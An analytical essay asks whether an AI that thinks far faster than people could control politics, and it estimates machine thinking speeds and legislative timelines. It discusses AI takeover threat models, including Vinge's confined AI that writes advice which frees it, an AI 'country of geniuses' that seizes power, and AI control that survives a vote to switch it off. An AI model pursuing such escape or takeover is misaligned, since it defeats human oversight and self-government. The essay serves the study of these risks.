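# Could a superintelligence that thinks faster than people control their politics?

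## The argument from speed, and what it would mean to control politics

The argument from speed is the claim that an artificial intelligence able to think thousands or millions of times faster than people could outmanoeuvre them in debates, elections and government, and eventually control their politics. It comes from the wider literature on superintelligence, a term for minds that far outdo the best human ones at nearly all intellectual work. Writers on superintelligence mostly discuss takeover or catastrophe rather than ordinary politics, so anyone who wants to judge the political version has to piece it together from what they say about fast minds in general.

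The strongest version of the argument is roughly that a faster machine could prepare each political move far more thoroughly than its opponents. A party's thinking time between moves is the thought it can complete between one political event and its next chance to act, measured in human working time. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a human adviser, and works without a break through the 60 hours between a Friday adjournment and a Monday vote, gets 6,000 hours of thinking time, or three years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A staffer who gives up the whole weekend gets perhaps 25. In a televised debate, a five-second pause gives the same machine more than eight minutes to consider its reply. Before every move, it could draft an answer, work out how each opponent would respond, and start again many times. Small advantages would add up until the opponents were always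 reacting to a position that the machine had prepared long before.

### What "faster" means

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three kinds of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

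Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps of thought that must follow one another. One person looking up a fact online at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one, as *Superintelligence 5* points out. Parallel capacity is how many separate lines of thought or conversations a system can run at once. It helps with tasks like stuffing campaign envelopes, which ten volunteers can do ten times as fast as one because nobody has to wait for anybody else. Quality of thought is separate from both speed and capacity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and he plainly doubted that it would.

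Serial speed can substitute for parallel capacity, but not the reverse. A mind a thousand times faster than a person, given a thousand telephone lines, could talk to a thousand voters at once, because people speak so slowly that each call would leave it idle almost the whole time. But a thousand people cannot finish a thousand steps that each depend on the one before in the time one person takes to do one step. Current language models produce text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Running a million copies of a model therefore adds a great deal of parallel capacity but no serial speed, so the number of copies is not evidence of faster thought.

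Serial speed can be measured by a speed ratio, which is the time a capable person needs for a piece of thinking divided by the time the AI needs to do it equally well. If a good adviser takes eight hours to prepare a briefing and an AI prepares an equally good one in 48 seconds, the ratio is 600. If the AI's briefing is worse, we can't calculate the ratio from those 48 seconds.

The speed at which an AI thinks also differs from the speed at which AI improves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He worries that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to something that reshapes the world. This concern is about improvement from one generation of models to the next, so a legislature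 could fall behind even if every model thought at a human pace.

### Four statements of the argument

Vinge gave an early, compact version of the argument in reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine what they produced. Vinge imagined a person shut in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could devise helpful advice that would incidentally set them free.

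If the captive in the story thinks a million times faster than its keepers, one year for it lasts about 32 seconds for them, so it can fit five years of planning into less than three minutes. But when a keeper spends two minutes reading a page of its advice, the captive waits nearly four years for a reaction. It therefore has almost unlimited time to think but very little conversation. Vinge himself put little weight on speed alone. He called it "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time (three weeks would be some 57,000 years for the captive). He thought the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about "strong superhumanity", in which the mind is different in kind.

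Bostrom describes what the world would be like for a fast mind, using the example of a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain. *On the potential of superfast minds*, by Milan, transcribes the passage. An emulation running at 10,000 times biological speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Outside events seem to crawl. When a friend drops a teacup, the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet over several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which at 10,000 times speed would seem like an hour and a quarter, still very slow.) Bostrom makes no claim about power in this passage, and if anything he draws attention to the waiting. According to *Superintelligence 5*,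 a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being very tiny or by living in a virtual one, but neither remedy helps a mind that has to deal with human voters and officials.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that by default humanity loses control of any superhuman AI it builds. In a companion page, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they write that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions, and they give a rough estimate of 10,000-fold for existing hardware. Such minds would not sleep and could copy themselves. They argue that a strong advantage on one or two dimensions may be enough for dominance, because human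 groups have repeatedly come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and strategic planning. Their example, the Spanish conquistadors, is a case of armed conquest, so it supports claims about elections or legislatures only indirectly.

The most recent of the four statements is also the most political. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. This country could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, research, "relationship building, and statecraft". Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance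 of taking over the world, by arms or through "influence and control", if for some reason it chose to.

Amodei is less clear about how fast the country thinks. His formal definition says that the model absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit it. A few paragraphs later he writes that AI systems operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. He does not reconcile these figures, and the difference is large. Over the 60-hour weekend, a ratio of ten yields 15 working weeks of thought, and a ratio of 300 yields nine working years. Amodei's geniuses are also numerous and cleverer than anyone alive, so his example does not show how much of the danger comes from speed. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise add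 copying and better thinking to raw speed.

In Amodei's second scenario, a human ruler uses the fast-thinking AI to produce propaganda tailored to each citizen and to get strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck". The distinction matters because a ruler already has offices, police and a claim to obedience, which an AI acting for itself would have to acquire.

### The five premises

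Put together for politics, the argument has five premises.

1. The AI is much faster in series. Its speed ratio must be high for political thinking, such as planning a campaign or anticipating a rival, and not just for arithmetic or typing.
2. Politics rewards thought done between moves. More thinking must produce a better next move, which requires headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom: a thousand years of study will not beat a careful child. Politics also contains bottlenecks, parts of the process that faster thinking does not shorten, such as a vote or a fixed notice period. A bottleneck can cut both ways. Fourteen days' notice delays the fast party exactly as long as the slow one, but at a ratio of 100 it also provides about seventeen working years in which to prepare.
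3. The AI has enough information to think about. Nobody can deduce a private promise between two party leaders simply by thinking for longer.
4. Its thinking becomes influence, which means changing what people or institutions decide. Somebody has to read the memo, believe it and act on it.
5. Its opponents are not equally fast. If the other side has a comparable AI, both sides get three years of thought over the weekend.

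These premises concern only whether an AI could control politics. Whether it would want to control anything is a separate question, and Amodei treats it as the key one.

The four statements cover the premises very unevenly.

| Premise | Vinge | Bostrom, on fast minds | Yudkowsky and Soares, on the companion page | Amodei, in the January essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Much faster in series | Assumes a ratio of a million | Assumes ratios of 10,000 and a million | Argue that physics permits 10,000 and more | States 10 to 100, then "hundreds" |
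| 2. Politics rewards thought between moves | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated; they cite strategic planning as a past source of dominance | States that diplomacy and strategy would become much more effective |
| 3. Enough information | States that limited data access would do | Unstated | Unstated | Gives the AI internet access and considers near-total surveillance |
| 4. Thinking becomes influence | States it for one captive and its keepers | Unstated | State it, and leave the fuller case to a later chapter of the book | States it |
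| 5. Opponents not equally fast | Builds it into the story | Unstated | Unstated | Argues for it |

The second premise most needs an argument of its own. Amodei comes closest to giving one when he expects powerful AI to improve diplomacy and strategy, but he does not say how much of the improvement would come from extra thinking between moves. In a later essay, he confidently asserts the fourth premise, writing of "enormous returns to intelligence" in terms of power in the world. Critics dispute this because they see intelligence and power as different things.

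Amodei does argue for the fifth. He grants that countermeasures to propaganda and cyberattack are conceivable, but only with "comparably powerful AI". He then gives reasons to doubt that such AI would exist or be enough. The leader may use its AI to build the next generation and pull further ahead, and AI systems across the industry share training methods, so they may fail in the same way at the same time. He adds that several rival states might each have powerful AI and hold one another in check abroad, while each represses a population that has none. A balance of power between states may therefore do nothing for the citizens and parties who would have to oppose a government's AI at home.

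### Four grades of outcome

"Controlling politics" can mean anything from changing one vote to ending self-government. We distinguish four grades of control and use a legislature to illustrate each.

At grade 1, the AI sways one decision, as lobbyists and constituents do every week. For example, a legislator who meant to oppose an amendment reads the AI's briefing and votes for it.

At grade 2, the AI wins most contests. Over a whole session, the bills it favours tend to pass and the ones it resists tend to fail, even though skilled opponents are trying to stop it. The members still make up their own minds, and the next session can repeal everything.

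Grade 3 is directing an institution through the people in it. Everyone keeps their title, but the party leaders, committee chairs and clerks rely on the AI to draft the bills, set the agenda and count the votes, so the chamber debates only what the AI has put before it. Authority is power that rests on other people accepting someone's right to decide. The AI's authority is borrowed, and the members can withdraw it by ceasing to listen. The historical Bismarck's power had the same limit. He directed Prussian and then German policy for decades, until Wilhelm II forced him out in 1890.

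Grade 4 is power that others cannot reverse. For example, if the legislature voted to switch the AI off, it would keep running, or if an election replaced every member, policy would not change. Only this grade is control in the full sense, which means reliably getting the decisions one wants, against opposition, with nobody else able to reverse them.

Vinge's captive achieves grade 1, since it needs only one decision by its keepers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe grade 4, and so does Amodei when he writes of a country imposing its will on everyone else. But his virtual Bismarck might reach only grade 3, and the ruler it advises would keep the power to dismiss it. People may also use the machinery to strengthen their own hold on power. Vinge remarked in passing that automating political meetings would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

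Evidence that an AI could reach a low grade of control is only weak evidence that it could reach a higher one. An experiment in which an AI changes people's minds on a single question is evidence about grade 1. Grade 2 would require repeated success against opponents who adapt. Grade 3 would require access to the people who hold the offices, and grade 4 would require a way to keep control when those people stop cooperating. Amodei makes the related point that AI companies reach tens or hundreds of millions of users but lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

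### The order of testing

The list gives a sensible order for testing the premises. The speed ratio comes first because it is the easiest to measure and every later calculation uses it. The next questions are how much of a political process thinking can affect, then how much thinking can work out from the available information, and then whether anybody acts on the result. Rivals come last because a rival's equal speed matters only if speed turns out to be useful.

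If a premise early in this order fails, the later premises can establish less. Suppose a good team runs out of useful things to work out about a bill after 80 hours, because the remaining uncertainty lies in facts it does not have. An AI with a speed ratio of two finishes those 80 hours of work before Monday. An AI with a ratio of 10,000 finishes in about half a minute, but more thinking after that does not improve its move. The fast AI still beats the staffer with 25 hours, but the enormous ratios in Bostrom and Vinge give it no further advantage in the quality of its move.

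The premises also have to hold jointly. If a reader gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming those before it hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. How much the argument requires also depends on the grade of control. Swaying one vote may take only a modest speed advantage and a lapse of attention by opponents, whereas irreversible power requires all five premises to keep holding after opponents understand what is happening. If a premise fails, that counts against speed as a route to political control, but an AI might still gain control through better judgement or force.

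## How much faster a machine could think

Published figures for how many times faster than a person a machine could think range from about 1 to several million. They differ so widely mainly because they measure different things. Some compare a transistor with a neuron, some describe a machine that nobody has built, and some measure how quickly today's models produce text. A speed ratio requires timings for both a person and the AI, and hardly any published figure includes both.

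### From neurons to transistors

The simplest comparison is between the speeds of a brain's parts and a computer's. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a neuron a top speed of about 200 firings a second (200 Hz) and a microprocessor about 2 billion clock cycles a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times faster. This ratio compares one clock cycle with one spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends out when it fires, and a thought takes a great many of either. A typical neuron also combines signals from a thousand or so others before it fires. To turn the ten million into a ratio for thinking, we need to know how many cycles, one after another, it takes to do the work of one spike.

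Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than people, and they derive this estimate in four steps in a note to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*

1. A transistor can switch on and off at least a billion times a second.
2. The fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second, so a transistor switches ten million times for each spike.
3. Suppose that the work of one spike takes 1,000 switches, each of which has to wait for the one before.
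4. Ten million divided by 1,000 leaves 10,000.

The result depends on the third step, which they consider generous to the brain. They begin with a cruder machine, in which each neuron is either firing or silent and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. It would run at the full speed of its transistors. But it would probably be too crude to do a brain's work, since real spikes vary in strength and timing, and its fixed circuits would prevent it from learning. So they allow hundreds of transistors for the state of each neuron, and they let the strength of a spike change a thousand times along its route, with each change depending on the last. Only the thousand changes slow the machine down, because they happen one after another, while the hundreds of transistors switch at the same time.

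For this estimate, the two authors count only the steps needed to pass a spike on, and leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus about the size of that computation, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in series. They do not mean to predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need, especially one that included its chemistry.

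If one spike took exactly a thousand more switches in a row, the ratio would fall from 10,000 to 5,000. It would take a million switches in a row to bring the ratio down to 10, so even a large error in the third step would leave the machine much faster. The estimate is weaker on hardware. The transistors exist, but the estimate assumes they have been wired into a machine with separate circuits for every neuron, all working at once. The computers that run AI models today have far fewer circuits, which they share among billions of connections, and they spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory.

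### What a clock tick does in a real chip

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil objects to any argument that starts from clock rates. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, ticks about a billion times a second, but he points out that no useful work finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350.

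A language model's basic operation is matrix multiplication, which combines a list of numbers with a large table of the model's weights, the values it learned in training. With all delays included, an A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock ticks, for even the smallest matrix multiplication. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

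A typical large model sends every token through about 100 layers in order, and each layer contains at least two multiplications that have to wait for each other. Erdil's calculation then runs:

- 100 layers × 2 multiplications = 200 multiplications in sequence
- 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds for each token
- 1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens a second

The model can't begin a token until it has finished the one before, so 50 tokens a second is a limit on its serial speed. The chip can work on many other people's requests during the 20 milliseconds each token takes, so its total output may be much higher. The A100's clock ticks about 28 million times per token. Using the clock rate as a measure of thinking speed gives an error of roughly that factor, and is probably the most common mistake in this discussion.

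From this Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. He also compared their computing power. By common estimates, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as an H100, Nvidia's best AI chip when he wrote. The leading models needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so a brain's worth of computing could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. That comparison measures capacity, not how long a chain of thought takes. Erdil prefers total computing power as a general measure of AI cognition, but his figure of 50 sequential tokens is more useful for estimating how much an adviser can work out over a weekend.

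The calculation is also specific to one generation of chips. The 100 microseconds came from how an A100 works, and a different design could shorten it.

### Turning tokens into a speed ratio

Suppose a capable person answers a hard question in 5 minutes, and a model gives an equally good answer after producing 20,000 tokens, most of them intermediate reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 400 seconds to the person's 300, so it works at 0.75 times the person's speed. At 1,500 tokens a second, it takes a little over 13 seconds and is 22.5 times as fast as the person.

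The same model looks far faster if we compare only typing speed. Erdil puts a quick human typist at about one word a second. At 50 tokens a second, or about 37 words, the model appears to be 37 times faster than the person, even though it took longer to answer the question. At 1,500 tokens a second, it appears more than 1,100 times faster. This comparison overstates the model's relative speed about fifty times in both cases, because the model wrote about 15,000 words to reach its answer and the person could have typed only 300 in the time available.

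Bostrom's factor of ten million falls to 0.75 once we count the model's steps and the clock ticks in each step. In 5 minutes, a neuron firing 200 times a second produces at most 60,000 spikes in a row. The model's 20,000 tokens, at 200 multiplications each, require 4 million multiplications in a row, about 67 times as many steps. Each multiplication takes 100 microseconds, or 200,000 ticks of a 2 GHz clock. Ten million divided by 67 and then by 200,000 is 0.75. The chip's clock ticks millions of times faster than a neuron fires, but this kind of model on this kind of chip loses the whole advantage, partly because it needs more steps in a row and mostly because each step takes so many ticks.

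The number of tokens matters as much as the rate. If the model needed only 2,000 tokens for the same answer, the ratio at 50 tokens a second would be 7.5, and if it needed 200,000 it would be 0.075. Developers let users choose how much a model reasons. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for its flagship model, lists five levels of reasoning effort and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, which would take about 43 minutes at 50 tokens a second. If a new chip doubles the token rate and the next model uses twice as many tokens, its answers may improve but will take just as long.

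A speed ratio also applies to only one task. Erdil estimates that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, while a model producing 50 tokens a second writes perhaps 20 times faster. In chess in 1997, he says, the ratio at equal quality was far below 1, because an engine on an ordinary home computer needed vastly more time to think than the top humans did to play at their level. Some commenters doubted that even unlimited time would have been enough. We therefore can't infer how fast an AI would plan a campaign from the speed of pocket calculators, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention as an example of machine speed.

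### The case for much faster models

In 2025, the writer Gwern Branwen argued for much higher speeds in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*. The essay works as a reply to Erdil, though it doesn't mention him. It starts from a Llama model with 70 billion weights that ran at 1,500 tokens a second, 30 times Erdil's figure, on special hardware from the chip company Cerebras. At that rate, the model finished its demonstration task in about 1.5 seconds.

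Cerebras gained this speed mostly by changing where the weights are stored. A GPU keeps them in separate memory chips and has to read them again for every token, so the speed of that memory limits how fast it can generate text. Cerebras instead uses memory built into the processor, which *Cerebras*, an article in the AI Central newsletter, says is about 1,000 times faster for individual lookups. This memory takes up far more space and costs far more. Cerebras made room for it by using a whole silicon wafer as a single chip, while other manufacturers cut the wafer into many.

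Gwern then lists ten ways to make a model even faster. Some reduce the number of tokens, such as pruning wasteful reasoning or designing programming languages with huge vocabularies so that a model can write a program in a few tokens. Others shorten the computation for each token, by merging layers or letting the model stop early on easy tokens. The rest change the hardware, by running chips at higher clock rates with better cooling, building a model's weights permanently into a chip, or computing with light.

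With all of these methods combined, Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" if the time fell from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, a further 150-fold. If a gain of that size carried over to the five-minute question, a ratio of 22.5 would become about 3,400. We should treat that ratio as optimistic, because several of the methods save time by making the model smaller or cruder, and the savings overlap, since producing tokens faster saves no time on tokens the model no longer produces. The demonstration was also a short programming job, and nobody knows whether the reasoning behind a political plan could be sped up as much. Gwern doubts that anyone would need programs that quickly, and offers the 10-millisecond figure mainly to weaken the assumption that human thought sets a natural speed limit.

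### Speeds in late 2026

Some of this has since happened. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its Standard speed. Standard speed is therefore about 54 tokens a second, very close to Erdil's figure for the A100. OpenAI also has an intermediate Fast mode, and its *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees business customers more than 80 tokens a second from the same model.

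Smaller models on special chips run much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers the first independent test of the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 Nvidia chips that also keep the weights in built-in memory. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. The next-fastest public service reached 870, but the test conditions favored the new rack, which handled one request at a time on a private connection while the other services were handling public traffic. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second. At that rate a whole token takes about 91 microseconds on average, less than Erdil allowed for a single multiplication.

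The table applies these speeds to the five-minute question, on the assumption that every system needs 20,000 tokens.

| System | Tokens a second | Time to answer | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | about 6 minutes | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | over 80 | about 4 minutes or less | over 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 27 seconds | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B, independent test | 3,431 | 6 seconds | 51 |
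| Gemma 4 31B, Nvidia's demonstration | 10,996 | 2 seconds | 165 |

The ratios in the two Gemma rows are a fair measure of speed only if such a small model can answer the question as well as the person can. That is doubtful for hard political judgements, so the ratio for GPT-5.6 Sol is a better guide to what a fast adviser could do in 2026.

Even the figure of 11 is probably too high for work that involves more than writing. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports tests by Cerebras on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and building financial models. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster than Standard, although it generates tokens up to 14 times faster. If it generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, about 12 per cent of Standard's time went on something else, such as waiting for software tools. In that case, even if the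 model generated tokens instantly, it would finish the tasks only about nine times faster than Standard.

Cerebras found a similar gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Sol finished seven times faster, although it produced tokens 11 times faster. Cerebras sells the hardware and so has an interest in the results, but they show a smaller advantage than token speed alone would suggest. Cerebras didn't time people on either test, so neither result shows how much faster the models are than people.

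### What speed costs

The easiest way to make a model faster has always been to use a smaller one. Fewer layers mean fewer sequential steps, but usually worse answers. The new services instead speed up the same model. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, for example, offers up to 2.5 times the output speed with no change in ability. It mainly speeds up the writing of the answer and does less to shorten the wait before the first token.

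Customers pay extra for this speed because it takes hardware away from other customers. When a GPU reads a model's weights from memory, it can use that one reading to produce tokens for many people. To serve one person as fast as possible, the company has to share each reading among fewer people. The fast chips in the Groq rack also have so little memory that a 31-billion-weight model needs about 62 of them, and the largest models need more than a thousand. A single Rubin GPU, Nvidia's newest, has 576 times as much memory as one of these chips.

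Still, the premium for speed seems to be falling. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic at first charged up to six times the standard price for the 2.5-fold speedup on Claude Opus 4.6, or $150 per million output tokens. It charges $40 for the newer Opus 5.5 in fast mode. OpenAI charges double for Fast mode on GPT-6 Astra. Since the start of October, it has also offered an Ultrafast version of Astra, which runs on Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that this version runs at up to eight times the Standard speed, but gives no rate in tokens. Harris was writing for Nvidia, so this is also a vendor's claim.

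These sums are small for a political organisation. If GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode wrote 80 tokens a second without a break through the 60-hour weekend before a Monday vote, it would produce about 17 million tokens. At $60 per million, that would cost roughly $1,000, plus the charge for whatever it reads. But at a ratio of 1.2, the organisation would get only as much thinking as a person could do in 72 hours.

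### Why more copies are not more speed

A party with a larger budget could run thousands of copies, but each would still think no faster than Erdil calculated. A data centre that produces a million tokens a second for 20,000 users gives each of them 50 tokens a second. Dividing its total output by one person's typing speed gives a ratio of about 750,000, which greatly overstates how fast any one copy thinks.

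In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg explains why the two can't be exchanged freely. He distinguishes a computation's total work from its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can shorten a computation only until it takes as long as its critical path. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes one processor 999 additions. With 500 processors, each can add one pair, then half of them can add those sums in pairs, and so on, giving the total after ten rounds. Tracing how three stars move under one another's gravity has no such shortcut, because each position depends on the one just before it.

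A campaign plan probably contains both sorts of work. Suppose it takes 100 hours, with a critical path of 20 hours because, for example, the message depends on which voters the party is after and the budget depends on the message. A million copies working at human pace still need 20 hours. A single copy with a speed ratio of 10 needs 10 hours, and many such copies need 2. A well-organised human team can also divide up the work, so many copies should be compared with a team, not with one person. Amodei's 50 million geniuses could explore many plans at once, but we can't tell from their number how soon any of them would finish a long chain of reasoning.

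Gwern describes two ways that copies of a model can make up for a lack of speed. The first is to have ten copies attempt the same problem and pick the best result, which might match the work of a model ten times larger and slower. This only helps if something can recognise the best answer. The second is to prepare in advance. While a model waits for somebody to reply, its copies can work out a response to each plausible reply, so a well-considered answer is ready at once. In a debate, a thousand copies could prepare for a thousand different questions. But the number of possibilities multiplies with every exchange. If each turn could go ten ways, a thousand copies could cover every course of the debate for three turns, and covering ten turns would take ten billion copies.

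### What physics allows

Present chips run far below the limits of physics. Sandberg notes that semiconductor and optical devices can switch in about a trillionth of a second, and that molecular computing could reach about 10¹⁵ switches a second before the energy began to break chemical bonds. He puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below that molecular limit. The most extreme bound he cites is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, for a one-kilogram computer whose matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

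Heat is a more immediate obstacle. A chip gives off more heat when its clock runs faster, and faster clocks usually need a higher voltage, which adds to the heat. This is the main reason clock rates have risen only slowly since processors reached 3 GHz in the early 2000s. Gwern's imagined chip runs at 100 GHz in a pool of coolant and would burn up instantly if the cooling failed.

Distance also limits speed, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about a foot in a nanosecond, so a computer that needs an answer from all its parts every nanosecond has to be smaller than that. A mind spread over two data centres 3,000 kilometres apart would wait about 14 milliseconds for each message to cross by optical fibre. If every token needed one crossing, it could produce no more than about 70 tokens a second. A very fast thinker therefore has to keep each chain of thought in one place.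 In the Groq rack, a signal takes 350 nanoseconds to pass from chip to chip, in which time light travels about 100 metres. The chips are much closer together than that, so most of the delay comes from the electronics, and engineers could still reduce it.

In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a machine that he or she estimated would run at one to two million times the speed of a brain. Every connection in a model would have its own multiplier, so none would have to wait for a shared circuit. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100 contains. Erdil replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, closer to the scale of a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light would need several microseconds to cross it, which would limit a single clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. That is only 300 times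 the 1,000 steps a second that the engineer attributed to the brain.

The engineer answered that the designers would spread the multipliers over thousands of separate chips, each with its own fast clock. Erdil responded that a token would still have to wait for signals to pass between the chips. Both points seem right to me. Separate clocks avoid the limit of 300,000 ticks, but a token that has to cross a kilometre of machinery once takes at least 3.3 microseconds. Twenty thousand tokens then take at least about 0.07 seconds, so the ratio on the five-minute question can't exceed about 4,500. The engineer also expected that nobody would build such a machine, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and power.

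At a ratio of 10,000, today's kind of model would have to answer the five-minute question in 0.03 seconds. It would need to produce about 670,000 tokens a second, which allows 7.5 nanoseconds, or 15 ticks at 2 GHz, for each of the 200 multiplications behind a token. In a large model, each multiplication involves adding up something like 10,000 products, which takes 14 rounds of additions even with unlimited circuits. If each round takes one tick and forming the products takes another, all 15 ticks are used and there is no time left to move signals. A ratio of a million would allow about a seventh of a tick for each multiplication.

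An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would probably need fewer tokens, fewer layers or a different design, because faster chips alone would not be enough. Nothing in physics rules out such an AI. The brain uses at most 60,000 spikes in a row where the model used 4 million multiplications, which is some evidence that much shorter chains can support good thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares may well be right about what is possible.

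What physics permits can be far from a sound forecast, though readers often treat it as one. A forecaster also has to explain who will pay for the machine and why they would prefer speed to a cleverer model or more customers. The Standard speed of a leading model in August 2026 was about the same as the speed Erdil had calculated for a much older chip, presumably because developers had used most of their better hardware for larger models and more users. Where customers have been willing to pay for speed, it has risen quickly. At Ultrafast's ratio of 11, the 60-hour weekend gives the machine about 675 hours of thought, or four months of full-time work. Whether the last of those months would improve the Monday move depends on how soon the returns to longer thinking diminish.

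## How much of a political process waits on thinking

A speed ratio of 11 applies to writing a briefing but not to passing a bill, because much of the time it takes to make a law goes on meetings, notice periods, votes and waiting for other people's answers. To estimate how much time faster thinking would save, we have to divide the process into steps and ask what people were waiting for at each one.

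### A European bill, step by step

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a convenient example because its dates are recent and public. Among other changes to the European Union's AI Act, it postpones the rules for high-risk systems. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, then the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each settle on a position. Negotiators from all three meet in "trilogues" to agree on a common text, which the Parliament and the Council must then formally approve.

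The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took 222 days from proposal to adoption. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and gives the main stages up to the Parliament's approval. A timeline on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) adds the drafts in between. The Council adopted the law on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

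| Stage | Dates | Days | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and first redraft | 19 November to 23 January | 65 | Analysis and drafting, but not the time others have to object |
| Redrafting in the Council and in committee | 23 January to 18 March | 54 | Writing and checking amendments, but not winning governments over |
| Wait for the full Parliament to adopt its position | 18 to 26 March | 8 | Almost nothing |
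| Trilogue negotiations | 26 March to 7 May | 42 | Preparing offers, but not the other side's decision |
| Final checks, translation and the Parliament's vote | 7 May to 16 June | 40 | Checks and translation, but not the date of the sitting |
| Wait for the Council's adoption | 16 to 29 June | 13 | Almost nothing |

These dates show how long each stage took, but not how much of that time people spent thinking. The first stage includes a fixed wait, because the EU treaties normally give national parliaments eight weeks to object before the Council can adopt a position. In the second stage, the Council's presidency issued compromise texts on 23 January, 28 January and 5 March. An AI might have written any of them in an hour, but the presidency also had to hear which governments would accept them. The trilogue negotiators failed to reach a deal in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament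 and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and did not reach one until May. The delay was more likely due to disagreement than to a lack of analysis.

We can still put rough limits on the saving. Suppose that half of the first 119 days, and a quarter of the 42 days of trilogues, was spent waiting for somebody to finish thinking. That is 70 days, or 32 per cent of the total. Without them, the bill would take 152 days and pass about 1.5 times as fast. Even if all 127 days before the Parliament adopted its position had been spent thinking, removing them would leave 95 days, and the bill would pass about 2.3 times as fast.

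The 222 days leave out the Commission's drafting and any court review. Faster thinking could probably shorten the drafting more, because fewer outsiders have to agree. The treaties give challengers two months from publication to bring a case, and a fast AI could write the application in an evening, but the court would still decide when to hear it.

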